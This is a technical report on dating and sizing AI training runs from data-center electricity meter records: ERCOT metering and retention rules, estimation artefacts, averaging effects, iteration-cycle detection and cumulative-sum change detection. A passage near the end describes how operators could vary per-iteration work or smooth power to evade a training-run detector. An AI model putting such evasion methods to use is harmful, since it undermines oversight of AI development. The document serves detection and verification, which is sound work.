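Real and reactive power also vary with grid voltage. *Impact of Grid-Interactive Data Center Microgrids on Grid Reliability* (2026) splits each into a part that varies with the square of the voltage, a part that varies with the voltage, and a part that stays constant. The shares are 10%, 10% and 80% for real power, and 40%, 20% and 40% for reactive power. With those shares, a 5% drop in voltage cuts real power by 1.5% and reactive power by 4.9%. The shares differ between sites because they depend on the cooling, the UPS and the correction equipment.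 NERC's *Data Center Load Modeling Technical Reference* (2026), a draft from the body that sets North American reliability standards, warns that this kind of model can fail altogether for sites with large UPS systems, filters or correction stages.

Measurements of how a whole data center's power factor varies with its load would settle much of this, but the public figures come mostly from models, which disagree even on whether the power factor is lagging or leading. *AC Assessment* assumes 0.98 lagging, which puts about 20 Mvar into channel 2 at 100 MW. In a simulation published in October 2026, sites run at about 0.97 leading, which puts 25 Mvar into channel 3 at the same load. Data center operators rarely disclose even their load profiles, according to Meier and colleagues. A utility could calculate how power factor varies with load from readings it already holds, and an analyst with a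 year of data could plot a site's kvarh against its kWh before interpreting any one change.

### Disconnection or a drop in computing

The simulation comes from *Data Center Load Reductions* (Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026), which examines sudden drops in load like those in Northern Virginia. It considers whether voltage and current at the connection point can show if the computers had less work or if equipment had switched from the grid to backup power.

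In steady conditions, a site's real and reactive power can be the same whether some of its equipment is disconnected or its computing demand is lower. One model treats the site's current as the connected share of the equipment multiplied by a quantity proportional to computing demand. A 100 MW site then draws 80 MW either with 80% of its equipment connected and full demand, or with all of its equipment connected and 80% of the demand. The voltage and current are identical in both cases, and so are the real and reactive power calculated from them.

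The proof assumes that a disconnection removes real and reactive current in the same proportion, which can be false at sites with filters. Albustami and colleagues simulated two 700 MW data centers with different power supply designs. When every converter stopped drawing power, the filters stayed energized and the remaining current was more than 99% reactive. After a drop in computing, 28% to 45% of the current was reactive. The sites had started at a power factor of about 0.97, meaning about 24% of the current was reactive. If the reactive current stayed fixed, a 40% cut in real power would raise its share to about 39%, so the fixed filters could account for most of the range.

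Partial disconnections had no such signature. The reactive share was 40% when converters on only some of the phases stopped, well within the range for a drop in computing, and 14% when a branch feeding support equipment tripped. In a third model, of a 300 MW cryptocurrency mine, breakers opened and cut the current to almost nothing, so a full disconnection left no reactive current to detect. The researchers had no field data, and they had removed pumps and fans from the data center models to fit the limits of their software license. In a real plant, lagging current from motors could cancel part of the filters' leading current.

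Fast recordings hold more information because protection can remove current within tens of milliseconds, whereas a change in computing reaches the grid through slower converter controls. Even so, in one simulated site where three of ten zones disconnected, a change in computing alone could imitate the result to within 3% of the current removed, while the prediction error in the case studies was as large as 22%. Using only measurements from the connection point, the method wrongly reported a disconnection in 47% to 86% of the events that had none. Adding data on computing demand removed those errors during the disturbance and left one after it, at the cryptocurrency mine. The demand data have to come from a point that stays live during a transfer, such as the UPS output, because power measured at the site's input falls whether load transfers or computing drops.

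### What survives in a 15-minute reading

The fast signal does not appear in the billing record. Removing 100 MW for 50 milliseconds reduces energy use by about 1.4 kWh, roughly a tenth of the 14.4 kWh that each count represents in the earlier metering example.

The leftover reactive current can still show up in the interval data if the disconnection lasts long enough. Meier and colleagues give typical UPS running times of one to two minutes at the largest cloud sites and five minutes at shared ones. Backup generators usually run for at least 20 to 30 minutes after a site transfers to them. A 30-minute transfer always covers at least one complete 15-minute interval, but a 20-minute transfer does so only about a third of the time. If the filters supply 20 Mvar and stay connected, a fully covered interval would contain almost no kWh and 5,000 kvarh in channel 3. An idle site that was still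 connected could hardly produce that reading, because its cooling and idle servers would use real energy.

When an event is shorter than the metering interval, the reading combines the event with normal operation. If the same 100 MW site disconnects for 5 of the 15 minutes, the meter stores 16,667 kWh and 5,000 kvarh. A one-third drop in load for the whole interval, with the filters unchanged, would give the same readings. Finer intervals from the same meter, if the utility has them, could distinguish the two cases.

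Disconnection may also stop the computing. Meier and colleagues report that AI training centers typically have no UPS units for their computers and rely on checkpoints, so a run there would halt when the supply failed and resume later. A single interval with almost no real energy could therefore mark an interruption in a run that continued for weeks.

A partial transfer that lasts for days is harder to recognize. If an operator moved most of a site's load to its own generators the same week a run was due to end, the kWh would fall and stay low, and the kvarh might look much as it would after a drop in computing. Fuel records or generator meters would show which had happened.

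## Collecting, checking and keeping the readings

At the end of each interval, the kWh and kvarh totals exist only in the meter at the delivery point. Before billing, a utility or market operator must copy them into its own database, check them and fill any gaps with estimates. An analyst who asks for a site's history will normally receive the database copy, so these steps can affect the apparent dates of a training run.

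### Who reads the meter

In Texas, either ERCOT or the local utility reads a data center's meter, depending on the customer. Under ERCOT's *Section 10* (2025), a chapter of its market rules, ERCOT reads the meters of power plants, batteries and other points where energy can flow onto the grid. Utilities read the rest and send ERCOT the data. A utility would normally read the meter of a data center that only consumes power. If the data center delivers 10 MW or more from its own generators, ERCOT reads the generation meter. A customer of 10 MW or more that has registered to adjust its load for the grid can also choose a meter that ERCOT reads.

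Clocks in the meters that ERCOT reads must stay within 1% of the settlement interval, or 9 seconds, while the limit for meters that utilities read is 5%, or 45 seconds. Even a clock that is 45 seconds slow would put only 4 MW of an 80 MW jump into the wrong reading. When ERCOT collects data, typically every day, it resets any clock outside the limit, which keeps drift from building up over a long run.

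The time stamps follow local clock time, including daylight saving. Clocks in Texas went forward on 8 March 2026, so that day has 92 readings instead of 96. If a run started at noon on 2 March and stopped at noon on 13 April, an analyst who counted forward from the start at 96 readings a day would date the stop to 11:00, an hour early.

According to ERCOT's *Section 11* (2024), each collection starts by checking the meter's identifier against a master file, which guards against storing one site's readings under another's name. If the usual connection fails, ERCOT can use a cell phone or satellite link, or load a file someone copied from the meter. After finding a fault, the utility has 12 hours to repair a metering point with no working backup meter, or five business days if there is a backup. ERCOT requires backup meters for generators and for points where power can flow both ways, so a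 site that only consumes power may not have one.

### Checks that a training run could trip

ERCOT checks the meters it reads for missing intervals, too many zeros or outages, and readings above or below set limits. It also compares the sum of the interval readings with the change in the meter's running total, and the main meter with the backup where there is one. If the running total rose by 2,400 MWh in a day but the 96 readings add up to 2,300 MWh, the series is missing 100 MWh, or one hour of energy at 100 MW.

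ERCOT also flags a change between consecutive readings that exceeds a set percentage. The published rule does not give the percentage, but it would affect the start and end of a run differently. A load that goes from 20 to 100 MW rises by 400%, but it falls by only 80% when it returns to 20 MW. A limit of 100% would flag the start but could never flag the end, because a load cannot fall by more than 100%. A flag should lead to a review, and the reading should stand if the reviewer finds that the load really changed.

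Utilities follow an industry standard, the Uniform Business Practices, to check the readings they collect, and ERCOT does not repeat the checks. ERCOT exempts utilities from two of the standard's manual checks on interval data, the spike check and the reactive channel check for kWh data. A single odd reading from a utility's meter may therefore enter the record without anyone looking at it. According to ERCOT's *2025 Protocol Library*, both protocol chapters changed again in December 2025, so some details may now differ.

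### How an estimate can hide a drop or invent one

ERCOT has to settle the market for every interval, so it estimates any customer readings that have not arrived in time. For some large business customers, it copies the readings from a whole earlier day, called a proxy day. The proxy day is the most recent day in the past 12 months that has data and fell on the same day of the week, with holidays treated as Sundays.

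For example, a site might draw 20 MW when idle and 100 MW during a training run that began on Monday 2 March. If the readings for Thursday 5 March fail to arrive, the estimate copies the latest Thursday with data, 26 February. That was before the run, so the estimate shows 20 MW all day. In the database, the run seems to stop at the end of Wednesday and start again 24 hours later. The load stayed at 100 MW, so the record is 1,920 MWh too low.

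Five weeks later a fault halts the run for 12 hours on Thursday 9 April, and that day's readings go missing too. This time the estimate copies Thursday 2 April, when the site drew 100 MW all day. The record therefore doesn't show the drop and is 960 MWh too high. If the run had ended for good at noon that Thursday, the estimate would have put the stop at midnight, 12 hours late.

Other customers get an estimate based on weather. ERCOT searches the previous 365 days for days of the same type whose highest temperature was within five degrees of the missing day's and came at a similar hour. It ranks them by how closely their hourly temperatures match, with a 70% weight on the temperatures and 30% on their changes from hour to hour. The method suits a shopping mall, but a data center's load depends mainly on the work its chips have been given, and the best match for a mild day in March might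 be a day in the previous November, months before the training run began. One category of customer, coded BUSIDRRQ, is on neither method's list, so anyone who suspects that such a customer's reading is an estimate would need to ask which method ERCOT used.

An estimate of this kind is often easy to find, because two real days almost never match to the kilowatt-hour in all 96 readings. If the readings for Thursday 5 March are identical to those for Thursday 26 February, they are almost certainly a copy. ERCOT also gives market participants a daily report of the proxy days it has selected.

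ERCOT has better options for the meters it reads itself. Under its metering guide, it can estimate missing readings from another meter or from SCADA, the system that sends live measurements to control rooms. In one of the guide's examples, lightning destroys both the main meter and the backup at a power plant. Over a comparable earlier period, the SCADA signals had added up to 30 MWh when the meter recorded 26 MWh, so ERCOT multiplies the signals for the missing period by 26 ÷ 30, which turns a total of 35 MWh into 30.3 MWh. The result may be off by a few percent, but unlike a proxy day, it rises and falls with the real load, so it can still date a change.

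Editing corrects readings that arrived but were wrong. In the guide's example, a current transformer fails on one of three phases, and the meter records only two-thirds of the energy. ERCOT multiplies the readings by 1.5 if test reports show that the phases normally carry equal loads. At a data center drawing 100 MW, the uncorrected record would show a sudden drop to 66.7 MW. If the correction started a day too early, the record would show 150 MW for that day.

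### The quality flag and the original reading

A quality flag is a code stored with a reading to mark whether it was measured, estimated or edited, or whether something unusual happened during the interval. ERCOT has meters flag intervals in which their own power supply fails, even if the outage lasts only three seconds. Suppose a meter loses its supply for 10 minutes of a 15-minute interval while the site keeps drawing 100 MW. It counts energy only for the other five minutes and stores 8,333 kWh, the same reading that an average load of 33 MW would produce. Only the flag or the entry in the event log shows that the meter lost power.

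Similarly, the only sign that the numbers for 5 March are invented is that they match those of an earlier Thursday. An analyst who had the flags would leave that day out and see a run that continued from Wednesday to Friday, with one day unknown. Without the flags, the analyst might report two runs.

The original readings can often fill the gap, because a broken connection doesn't stop the meter from recording. If a technician recovers them, they replace the estimate. If the interval readings are lost but someone has the meter's running totals from the midnights at the start and end of the day, the difference between them is the day's energy. For 5 March it would be 2,400 MWh instead of the estimated 480, which would show that the run did not stop. For 9 April it would be 1,440 MWh, which is consistent with 12 hours at 100 MW and 12 at 20 MW. That total doesn't show when the halt began, and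 a smaller cut lasting all day would give the same figure.

### Settlement and later corrections

Once the readings pass the checks, ERCOT adds them to those of other customers served by the same retailer, adjusts the total for energy lost on the lines, and adds a share of the energy that no meter accounts for. In allocating that unmetered energy, it gives customers with interval meters at transmission voltage a tenth of the weight it gives small customers without interval data. The resulting totals determine what the retailer pays in the wholesale market, but they are a poor source for dating a run because they combine the site's load with others. The site's utility and retailer can still get its own series as a separate extract.

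ERCOT settles the same day more than once, as better data come in. If a reading it collected changes between settlements, ERCOT sends the utility and the retailer a new copy of the usage. For generation and storage meters, it has to supply edited data by noon on the tenth business day after the edit. A copy of the example site's record that a retailer downloaded in mid-March could therefore show the false drop on 5 March, while one downloaded in June might show a steady 100 MW, even if neither file is corrupt. The analyst needs to know when each copy was made, because the later one is usually more reliable.

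Gaps in the readings can last for weeks. ERCOT sends each utility a report of customers for which it has received no data for 38 days, which is most of a six-week training run. A utility would probably notice missing data from a 100 MW customer much sooner, because that customer's bill is very large.

### Three clocks

How long a reading lasts depends on where it is stored, and the copy in the meter is the first to be lost. The 2026 edition of ERCOT's guide requires each meter that ERCOT reads to store at least 45 days of 15-minute data for every required channel, which is 4,320 readings per channel. Once the memory is full, each new reading overwrites the oldest one. Newer recorders must also be able to record at five-minute intervals, at which a meter with only the minimum memory would hold 15 days. Meters that utilities read may hold more or less, because the 45-day rule was not written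 for them.

The live database is the copy that staff can search directly. Utilities keep theirs in a meter data management system, where they also check and correct the readings. The archive is slower storage for older data. ERCOT's *Section 17* (2021) requires the market operator to keep data available online for four years from the day it created or received them, and to keep archived data for seven years in total. The rule covers data that ERCOT's market rules require. It does not mention interval readings, but it very probably includes them, because the market rules require ERCOT to collect them for settlement. The dates in ERCOT's *Current Protocols* suggest that the 2021 edition was still in force in 2025.

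US federal rules require much less. *Preservation of Records of Public Utilities and Licensees*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), sets retention periods for utilities under the jurisdiction of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which excludes most utilities that operate only inside ERCOT. The entry closest to interval readings is "maximum demand, and demand meter record cards", which a utility must keep for one year. The wording dates from a time when meters drew charts on paper. A utility may destroy records that the schedule does not list, unless it uses them in place of listed ones. If a utility bills demand from interval readings and has no record cards, the one-year period arguably applies to the readings because they replace the cards, but the schedule does not settle the point.

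The Texas Administrative Code requires retail electric providers, the companies that sell power to customers, to keep the records needed to show compliance with the state commission's rules and to support investigations of customer complaints. They must keep these records for at least two years. The rule does not mention interval readings, though a provider might well need them to answer a complaint about a bill.

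| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period | Does the rule cover interval readings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute data in the meter | Meters that ERCOT reads | 45 days | Yes, by name |
| Data required by ERCOT's market rules | ERCOT | 4 years online, 7 in total | Very probably |
| Demand meter record cards | Utilities under FERC | 1 year | Arguable |
| Compliance and complaint records | Texas retail providers | 2 years | Only if needed for those purposes |
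| Substation and transmission line logs | Utilities under FERC | 3 years | No |
| Monthly revenue summaries by customer class | Utilities under FERC | 5 years | No |

These periods are minimums. A utility may keep 15-minute readings longer because of its own policy or database configuration, either of which can change without a change in the law. Britain and Australia settle their markets under their own codes, so the Texas periods may not apply there.

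Substation logs could be a useful second source because federal rules make utilities keep them three times as long as demand cards. If a log records hourly load on the line that feeds a data center, researchers might be able to use it to date a training run even after the billing data are gone. The amount of detail in the logs will vary by utility.

### What is left of a six-week run

The table below assumes that someone asks about the run of 2 March to 13 April after it has ended, and that every party has kept only what its rule requires. The second column is for a meter that ERCOT reads, and the last is for a utility outside Texas whose interval readings fall under the one-year rule.

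| Time since the run ended | In the meter | At ERCOT | At the utility outside Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | The last 15 days of the run, and the stop | The whole run, online | The whole run |
| One year | Nothing | The whole run, online | Nothing guaranteed |
| Five years | Nothing | The whole run, in the archive | Nothing guaranteed |

The meter stores readings for only slightly longer than the run lasts. On the day the run ends, it still holds the readings from the start and from three days of idle load before it. Three days later, it no longer holds the readings from the start. By 13 May its oldest reading is from 29 March, so a technician sent to the site could confirm the halt on 9 April but could no longer check the estimate for 5 March. The database would be the only record of that day.

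A one-year retention period runs separately for each reading, so on 2 March of the following year the utility may delete the readings that show the run starting, and on 13 April those that show it stopping. Someone who requests the data in late March could receive a series that begins in the middle of the run, already at 100 MW, with no sign of when the load rose.

The availability of readings after five years depends on the market operator. Under ERCOT's rule, they are past the guaranteed online period but stay in the archive for about two more years. Using them also requires the flags and knowledge of what the codes mean. ERCOT has to keep a catalog of what its data elements mean and update it when its systems change, and an auditor has to examine its data and documentation at least every three years. If an archive kept the kWh but dropped the flags, the false stop on 5 March would look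 like a real measurement.

The archive isn't open to the public. Staff of the Texas utility commission and the independent market monitor can query it remotely, but the section does not authorize ERCOT to release one company's protected information to another. An outside inspector would need either legal authority to obtain the data or the customer's consent.

Under the federal rules, a utility involved in litigation, a complaint or a government proceeding must keep all relevant records, even those the retention schedule would let it delete. If a regulator opened a proceeding about the example site in February of the following year and the utility was a party to it, the utility would have to keep the readings for the whole run. If the proceeding opened in May, the utility might already have deleted the readings lawfully, in which case it would not have to file the certified statement that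 FERC requires when a utility loses records early.

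## What averaging over 5 to 30 minutes keeps and removes

Even a complete and correctly flagged series for the run of 2 March to 13 April records only the average load in each interval. The load itself changes much faster. It swings with each iteration cycle (the repeated compute and communication phases, often about one second long), drops when the machines save their work, and falls close to idle when a fault stops the job. Some of these changes shift an interval reading by tens of megawatts, and others by less than one meter count.

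### Idle and training power

The clearest public measurements come from single servers. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) metered a server with eight H100 GPUs at Brookhaven National Laboratory and sampled its power once a minute.

| What the server was doing | Median power | Compared with language model training |
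|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.86 kW | 23% |
| Training an image classifier, 512 images per step | 4.68 kW | 59% |
| Training the same classifier, 4,096 images per step | 6.26 kW | 79% |
| Training a language model (Llama2-13b) | 7.92 kW | 100% |
| Stress test of GPUs and CPUs | 8.43 kW | 106% |

The server never reached its manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kW. Its idle level of 23% is about twice the 12% implied by Vercellino and colleagues' measurements, probably because they measured only GPUs and CPUs, while Latif and colleagues metered the whole machine, including fans and memory. If a whole site behaved like this server, a 100 MW training load would fall to about 23 MW with no job running.

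In the middle rows, the same machine drew from 59% to 100% of its language model figure depending on the training job, so replacing one job with another on the same chips can shift the site's load by tens of megawatts.

Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues (2026) write in *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* that no public source gives the size of second-by-second load swings for a whole facility. They calibrated their model to a simulated 10 MW facility that Vercellino and colleagues built from server measurements. Its computing load is 1.2 MW with every server idle and 7.1 MW with every server busy, which is still well below the facility's rating.

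### From the first test to the steady period

A site's load often rises before the run begins, because engineers test the equipment. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta prepared a 150 MW data center with about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. The engineers ran a benchmark model, sampled power every three seconds, and then raised the power limit on each GPU from 960 to 1,020 W. An extra 60 W on 83,000 GPUs is about 5 MW, so a change of settings can produce a small step in the readings even when no new job starts.

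Stress tests produce larger steps. The one in the table lasted 77 minutes, long enough to fill four or five complete 15-minute readings. If an operator ran such a test across a whole site, it could set a higher peak than the training run that followed.

*Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (2026) divides a job's power trace into a warmup, when little of the model is in GPU memory; a startup, when the model is loaded but the GPUs are not yet computing; and the training itself, when GPU utilization stays at 50% or more. The big increase in load comes with the training phase, so meter data can be used to date the first training steps rather than the launch of the job, which came about three minutes earlier in the tests by Vercellino and colleagues.

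In Chaudhary and colleagues' model, cooling starts to respond 90 seconds after a change in computing. Air handlers then approach their new level with a time constant of about one minute and chillers with one of about two, so the chillers have made 95% of their change roughly seven and a half minutes after the change in computing. Five-minute readings could therefore show a jump in computing power in one interval and part of the cooling increase in the next. The model's cooling figures come from the literature, and the researchers have not checked them against metered cooling power.

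The load then settles. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) shows that GPU power during a real pretraining run (the first and longest stage of building a language model) was consistent while the model trained and dropped quickly whenever the machines saved a checkpoint. At a finer time scale, the steady period is a square wave. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) plots the power of eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter model, and it drops at the same regular moments on all of them. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), the same synchronized step in power passes from the racks through the substation to the interconnection point, because the whole job stays in lockstep.

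### Pauses, faults and the end of the run

Checkpoints cause deeper drops than the ordinary cycle does at many sites. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) found that while a small language model was training, the current feeding the GPU fell from its peak almost to idle during each checkpoint. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that a large cluster loses 80% to 95% of its load within a fraction of a second at the ends of iterations, and also every few minutes during checkpoints, restarts and faults.

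The length of the pauses is less certain. Some checkpoints take seconds, but Chaudhary and colleagues assume pauses of 30 seconds to 3 minutes about every 10 to 20 minutes, during which servers draw 40% of their usual busy power. Under those assumptions, a run spends about 7.5% of its time saving checkpoints, which lowers its average load by about 4.5%.

Operators also pause training to evaluate the model. When Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator on 16 servers, power swung between about 12 and 48 kW during the evaluation phases.

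Ardestani and colleagues point out that a fault in one place can also lower the power of all the other GPUs, because every step waits for the slowest one. If the fault ends the job, the operator has to reload the model and repeat the startup before the GPUs return to full power. A restart may therefore keep the load low for several minutes even when the repair is quick.

A waiting job can hide the end of a run by starting on the freed servers, and a busy site will usually have a job waiting. Chaudhary and colleagues simulated a facility whose servers were 80% occupied, and 76% of its jobs had to queue.

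### The averaging formula

Suppose a load swings regularly around its average, *f* times a second, and a meter averages it over τ seconds. Averaging multiplies the size of the swing by

|sin(π*f*τ) ÷ (π*f*τ)|

The factor is close to 1 for changes much slower than the interval. It is zero when the interval contains a whole number of cycles, because the highs and lows cancel. The sine is never larger than 1, so the factor never exceeds 1 ÷ (π*f*τ), however the cycles line up with the meter's clock.

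Take a site that draws 100 MW while its chips compute and 70 MW while they communicate, with communication taking 35% of each one-second cycle. Its average load is

0.65 × 100 + 0.35 × 70 = 89.5 MW.

A square wave is the sum of sine waves, the largest of which has the same period as the cycle. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the size of each one. Here the largest swings 17.0 MW above and below the average. Averaging over 900 seconds multiplies that swing by at most 1 ÷ (900π), or 0.00035, so the 15-minute reading keeps at most 6 kW of it.

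The smaller sine waves, which give the cycle its sharp edges, raise the worst case to 7.6 kW. That is about an eighth of one meter count in the earlier example (58 kW) and less than 2% of the roughly 470 kW error possible at 100 MW with a class 0.2 meter and class 0.3 transformers. A 5-minute reading keeps at most 18 kW of the main swing, and a 30-minute reading keeps at most 3 kW.

Slower cycles leave more variation in the averaged readings. Krajacic and colleagues give a range of 0.05 to 1 cycle per second for training loads, and at 0.05 cycles per second a swing of the same depth could leave 120 kW in a 15-minute reading. Real iterations also differ from one another. If each varied independently by as much as the simulated ones in the next section, averaging 900 of them would leave random variation of about 140 kW. Neither amount would stand out at a site where a change in the weather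 can shift the load by megawatts.

### Detecting the iteration cycle with a faster meter

A faster meter could record the cycle itself. Kimpson and colleagues used their detection method to find how fast it would have to be.

Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a large site, so all their detection rates come from synthetic data. The training loads follow a model from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), in which each iteration alternates between high and low power at 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second. Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift in speed to imitate real runs. In each simulated site, one dominant run took 90% of the computing power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs ran in the background. For comparison, they replaced the dominant run with inference and left the background unchanged.

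Each test used five minutes of data. The method cuts the recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and calculates how much of the power variation in each piece occurs at each frequency. It then searches for the strongest line whose frequency changes only gradually from one piece to the next. A training run produces such a line at its iteration rate, while inference, in the researchers' model, spreads its variation over many frequencies. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1% of the recordings without a dominant training run exceeded it.

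With 200 recordings of each kind, the method detected every run when the drift in speed was modest, and 96% at the largest drift tested. A simpler test for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% when the iteration rate drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

Two samples a second were enough only if each averaged over no more than half a second.

| Simulated meter | Training runs detected |
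|---|---|
| 20 samples a second, no averaging | 96% to 100%, depending on drift |
| 2 samples a second, no averaging | Close to 100% |
| 20 samples a second, each averaged over 0.5 s | 94% |
| 20 samples a second, each averaged over 1 s | 32% |
| 1 sample a second, no averaging | 33% |
| 1 sample every 2 seconds, no averaging | No better than chance |

The fourth row follows from the averaging formula. With τ = 1 second, the factor is zero at one cycle per second, which is in the middle of the frequency range for training runs. With τ = 0.5 seconds, the factor at that frequency is 0.64, so most of the swing remains.

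The minimum of two samples a second assumes that the meter doesn't filter out fast variation before sampling. At that rate, an unfiltered meter records cycles faster than one per second as slower ones, which the method can still detect. Many real instruments do filter, which would remove those cycles. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that a meter with a sharp filter would need at least 3.4 samples a second.

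A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window would give about three false alarms a day, so the researchers also combined results over a full day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. They used this test against operators who deliberately varied the work in each iteration. The most effective variation hid training in up to 73% of windows, but the test still caught 87% of those runs within a day. In small-scale training on one GPU, that variation needed 93% more computing to reach the same result.

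The model of training behind these detection rates is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real traces. They also assume that the wiring and power supplies between the chips and the meter do not alter the cycle.

That assumption may fail at large sites even when the operator isn't trying to hide anything. Meta's engineers run a small dummy program on each GPU that keeps it busy when the training job would otherwise let its power fall. Ardestani and colleagues report that this completely removed the training pulses from the load of a region-scale cluster and reduced performance by less than 3%. In the simulations, raising the power of the communication phase didn't hide any run from the detector, so either the detector can use traces too faint for Meta's engineers to worry about, or the simulated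 smoothing was less thorough than Meta's. Recordings from a smoothed site would show which explanation is right.

Billing intervals are far too long to show the iteration cycle, but smoothing the load could still affect the billing record. If the operator of the example site began filling every dip from 70 MW back up to 100 MW, the interval readings would rise from 89.5 to 100 MW that day, even though the training run had not changed.

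### What remains in the interval readings

Pauses of a minute or more still show up in the averaged readings, in proportion to their length. When a pause falls entirely within one interval, the reading drops by the cut in power multiplied by the share of the interval the pause occupies. If a site averages 90 MW while training and falls to 40 MW during a pause, the cut is 50 MW.

| Length of pause | Drop in a 5-minute reading | Drop in a 15-minute reading | Drop in a 30-minute reading |
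|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.8 MW | 0.3 MW | 0.1 MW |
| 1 minute | 10 MW | 3.3 MW | 1.7 MW |
| 3 minutes | 30 MW | 10 MW | 5 MW |

A one-minute pause should be obvious in 5-minute data from a steady site. In 15-minute data it lowers the reading by 3.7% of the load, which might be noticeable on a calm night but not on a hot afternoon when the chillers are cycling. In 30-minute data, ordinary changes in cooling could easily hide it. A pause that crosses the boundary between two intervals is harder to notice because each reading shows only part of the drop.

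As with short disconnections, the size of a drop is not enough to identify its cause. A 15-minute reading that falls by 3.3 MW from 90 MW could reflect one minute at 40 MW or a full 15 minutes at 86.7 MW, perhaps because a cool front let the chillers slow down.

Averaging can also make regular pauses appear to repeat at the wrong interval. Suppose the site saves a checkpoint every 20 minutes, starting on the hour, and each takes 2 minutes. The 5-minute readings would show the correct 20-minute cycle, with one reading of 70 MW followed by three of 90 MW. The 15-minute readings would repeat every hour, with three readings of 83.3 MW followed by one of 90 MW. The 30-minute readings would also repeat every hour, alternating between 83.3 and 86.7 MW. An analyst who mistook the hourly cycle for the checkpoint interval would underestimate how often the site paused. In practice, the time between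 checkpoints varies, which would blur much of the pattern into a slightly lower and noisier average.

Longer stoppages lower the readings more, but a reading falls to the idle level only if the stoppage covers a whole interval. As with transfers to backup power, a stoppage is certain to cover a whole interval only if it lasts at least twice as long as the interval.

If a fault halts a training run from 14:05 to 14:45 and the load falls from 90 to 20 MW, the 15-minute readings from 14:00 to 15:00 are 43.3, 20, 20 and 90 MW. The two readings of 20 MW show that the computers stopped completely for at least half an hour. The half-hour readings are 31.7 and 55 MW, so neither falls to 20 MW, and the fault could be mistaken for an hour in which the site ran at about half its usual load.

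## Dating a run and estimating its size

An analyst dates a run from stored meter readings by finding changes in average load that are too large or too lasting to be noise. The analyst removes the site's usual daily, weekly and weather-related patterns, locates the change points that remain, uses them to mark a start, a steady period and a stop, and estimates the uncertainty of each date. The energy used between the start and the stop then gives a rough size for the run, provided other evidence shows that the load was training.

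### Removing the ordinary pattern

Raw interval records usually need cleaning. Fowler, Colotelo and colleagues reviewed 23 million readings from more than 1,000 building meters on US Army bases in *Simplified Processing Method for Meter Data Analysis* (2015). They found negative values, implausibly high values, zeros and missing time stamps. In one building's record, zeros made up 6.2% of the readings, and about as many readings were missing. They suggest questioning any dataset in which more than a quarter of the values are estimates or corrections.

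Some meter data errors look like changes in load. In one example, a meter's running total is missing between 11:00 and 16:00. Subtracting the earlier total from the later one gives the energy for five hours, but the file lists it against a single hour. At a site drawing a steady 100 MW, the same gap would put 500 MWh in one hourly reading, so the load would seem to jump to 500 MW.

Fowler and colleagues fill gaps in meter data with estimates because they want reliable monthly and annual totals. For dating a run, it is safer to leave the gaps empty, because estimates such as ERCOT's proxy days can distort the record.

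The next step is to remove the weekly cycle. Subtracting the reading taken a week earlier removes it but makes a long run look like a one-week job. If the load rises from 20 to 100 MW and stays there for six weeks, the difference is 80 MW for the first week and zero for the next five. A 12-hour fault would also appear twice, as a drop on the day and as a rise a week later.

A better method is to subtract each week's median load, then take the median of the remainder across all weeks for each of the 672 quarter-hours in a week. This gives a typical weekly shape that excludes the run's overall level. Because of the medians, the weeks in which the run starts or stops have little effect on the shape.

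Weather needs a separate correction, and its size can depend on the load. Suppose that at 100 MW the site uses an extra 0.2 MW for every degree Celsius above 15, but only 0.05 MW when the chips are idle and there is less heat to remove. A 30-degree afternoon then adds 3 MW during a run. A correction fitted only to the idle weeks would remove 0.75 MW of that and leave a 2.25 MW bump on each such afternoon. The analyst can avoid this by roughly locating the large change points, fitting the weather correction separately to each period between them, and then searching for change points again.

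The examples below assume that after these corrections the 15-minute readings still vary randomly around their average with a standard deviation of 3 MW.

### The cumulative-sum test

A single reading 5 MW above normal means little when the noise is 3 MW, but five such readings in a row mean a lot. The cumulative-sum test adds up the excess over time. According to Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and factories use it to notice when a production process has drifted. For each new reading *x*ᵢ, the analyst updates a running sum:

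*C*ᵢ = max(0, *C*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − *μ* − *K*)

Here *μ* is the normal load and *K* is an allowance, usually half the size of the rise the analyst wants to detect. Ordinary readings fall below *μ* + *K* on average, so they pull the sum back toward zero, its minimum. A lasting rise pushes the sum past a threshold *H*, and the test raises an alarm. A second sum, with the signs reversed, detects falls.

Suppose the normal load is 40 MW and the analyst wants to detect a 10 MW rise, using an allowance of 5 MW and a threshold of 15 MW. The load rises to about 50 MW at 14:00.

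| Interval ending | Reading | Reading minus 45 MW | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 43 MW | −2 MW | 0 MW |
| 14:15 | 52 MW | 7 MW | 7 MW |
| 14:30 | 47 MW | 2 MW | 9 MW |
| 14:45 | 53 MW | 8 MW | 17 MW |

The alarm comes at 14:45, after three readings. This is about as expected, since each reading after the rise adds 5 MW on average and the threshold is 15 MW. The analyst should date the rise in load to about 14:00, when the sum was last at zero, rather than to the alarm time.

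Smaller rises take much longer to detect. For a rise of 2 MW, with an allowance of 1 MW and the same threshold, each reading adds only 1 MW on average, so the alarm takes about 15 readings, or nearly four hours. The smaller allowance also lets more noise through. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay use an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund for the average number of readings before an alarm:

*L* = (e^(−2Δ*b*) + 2Δ*b* − 1) ÷ 2Δ²

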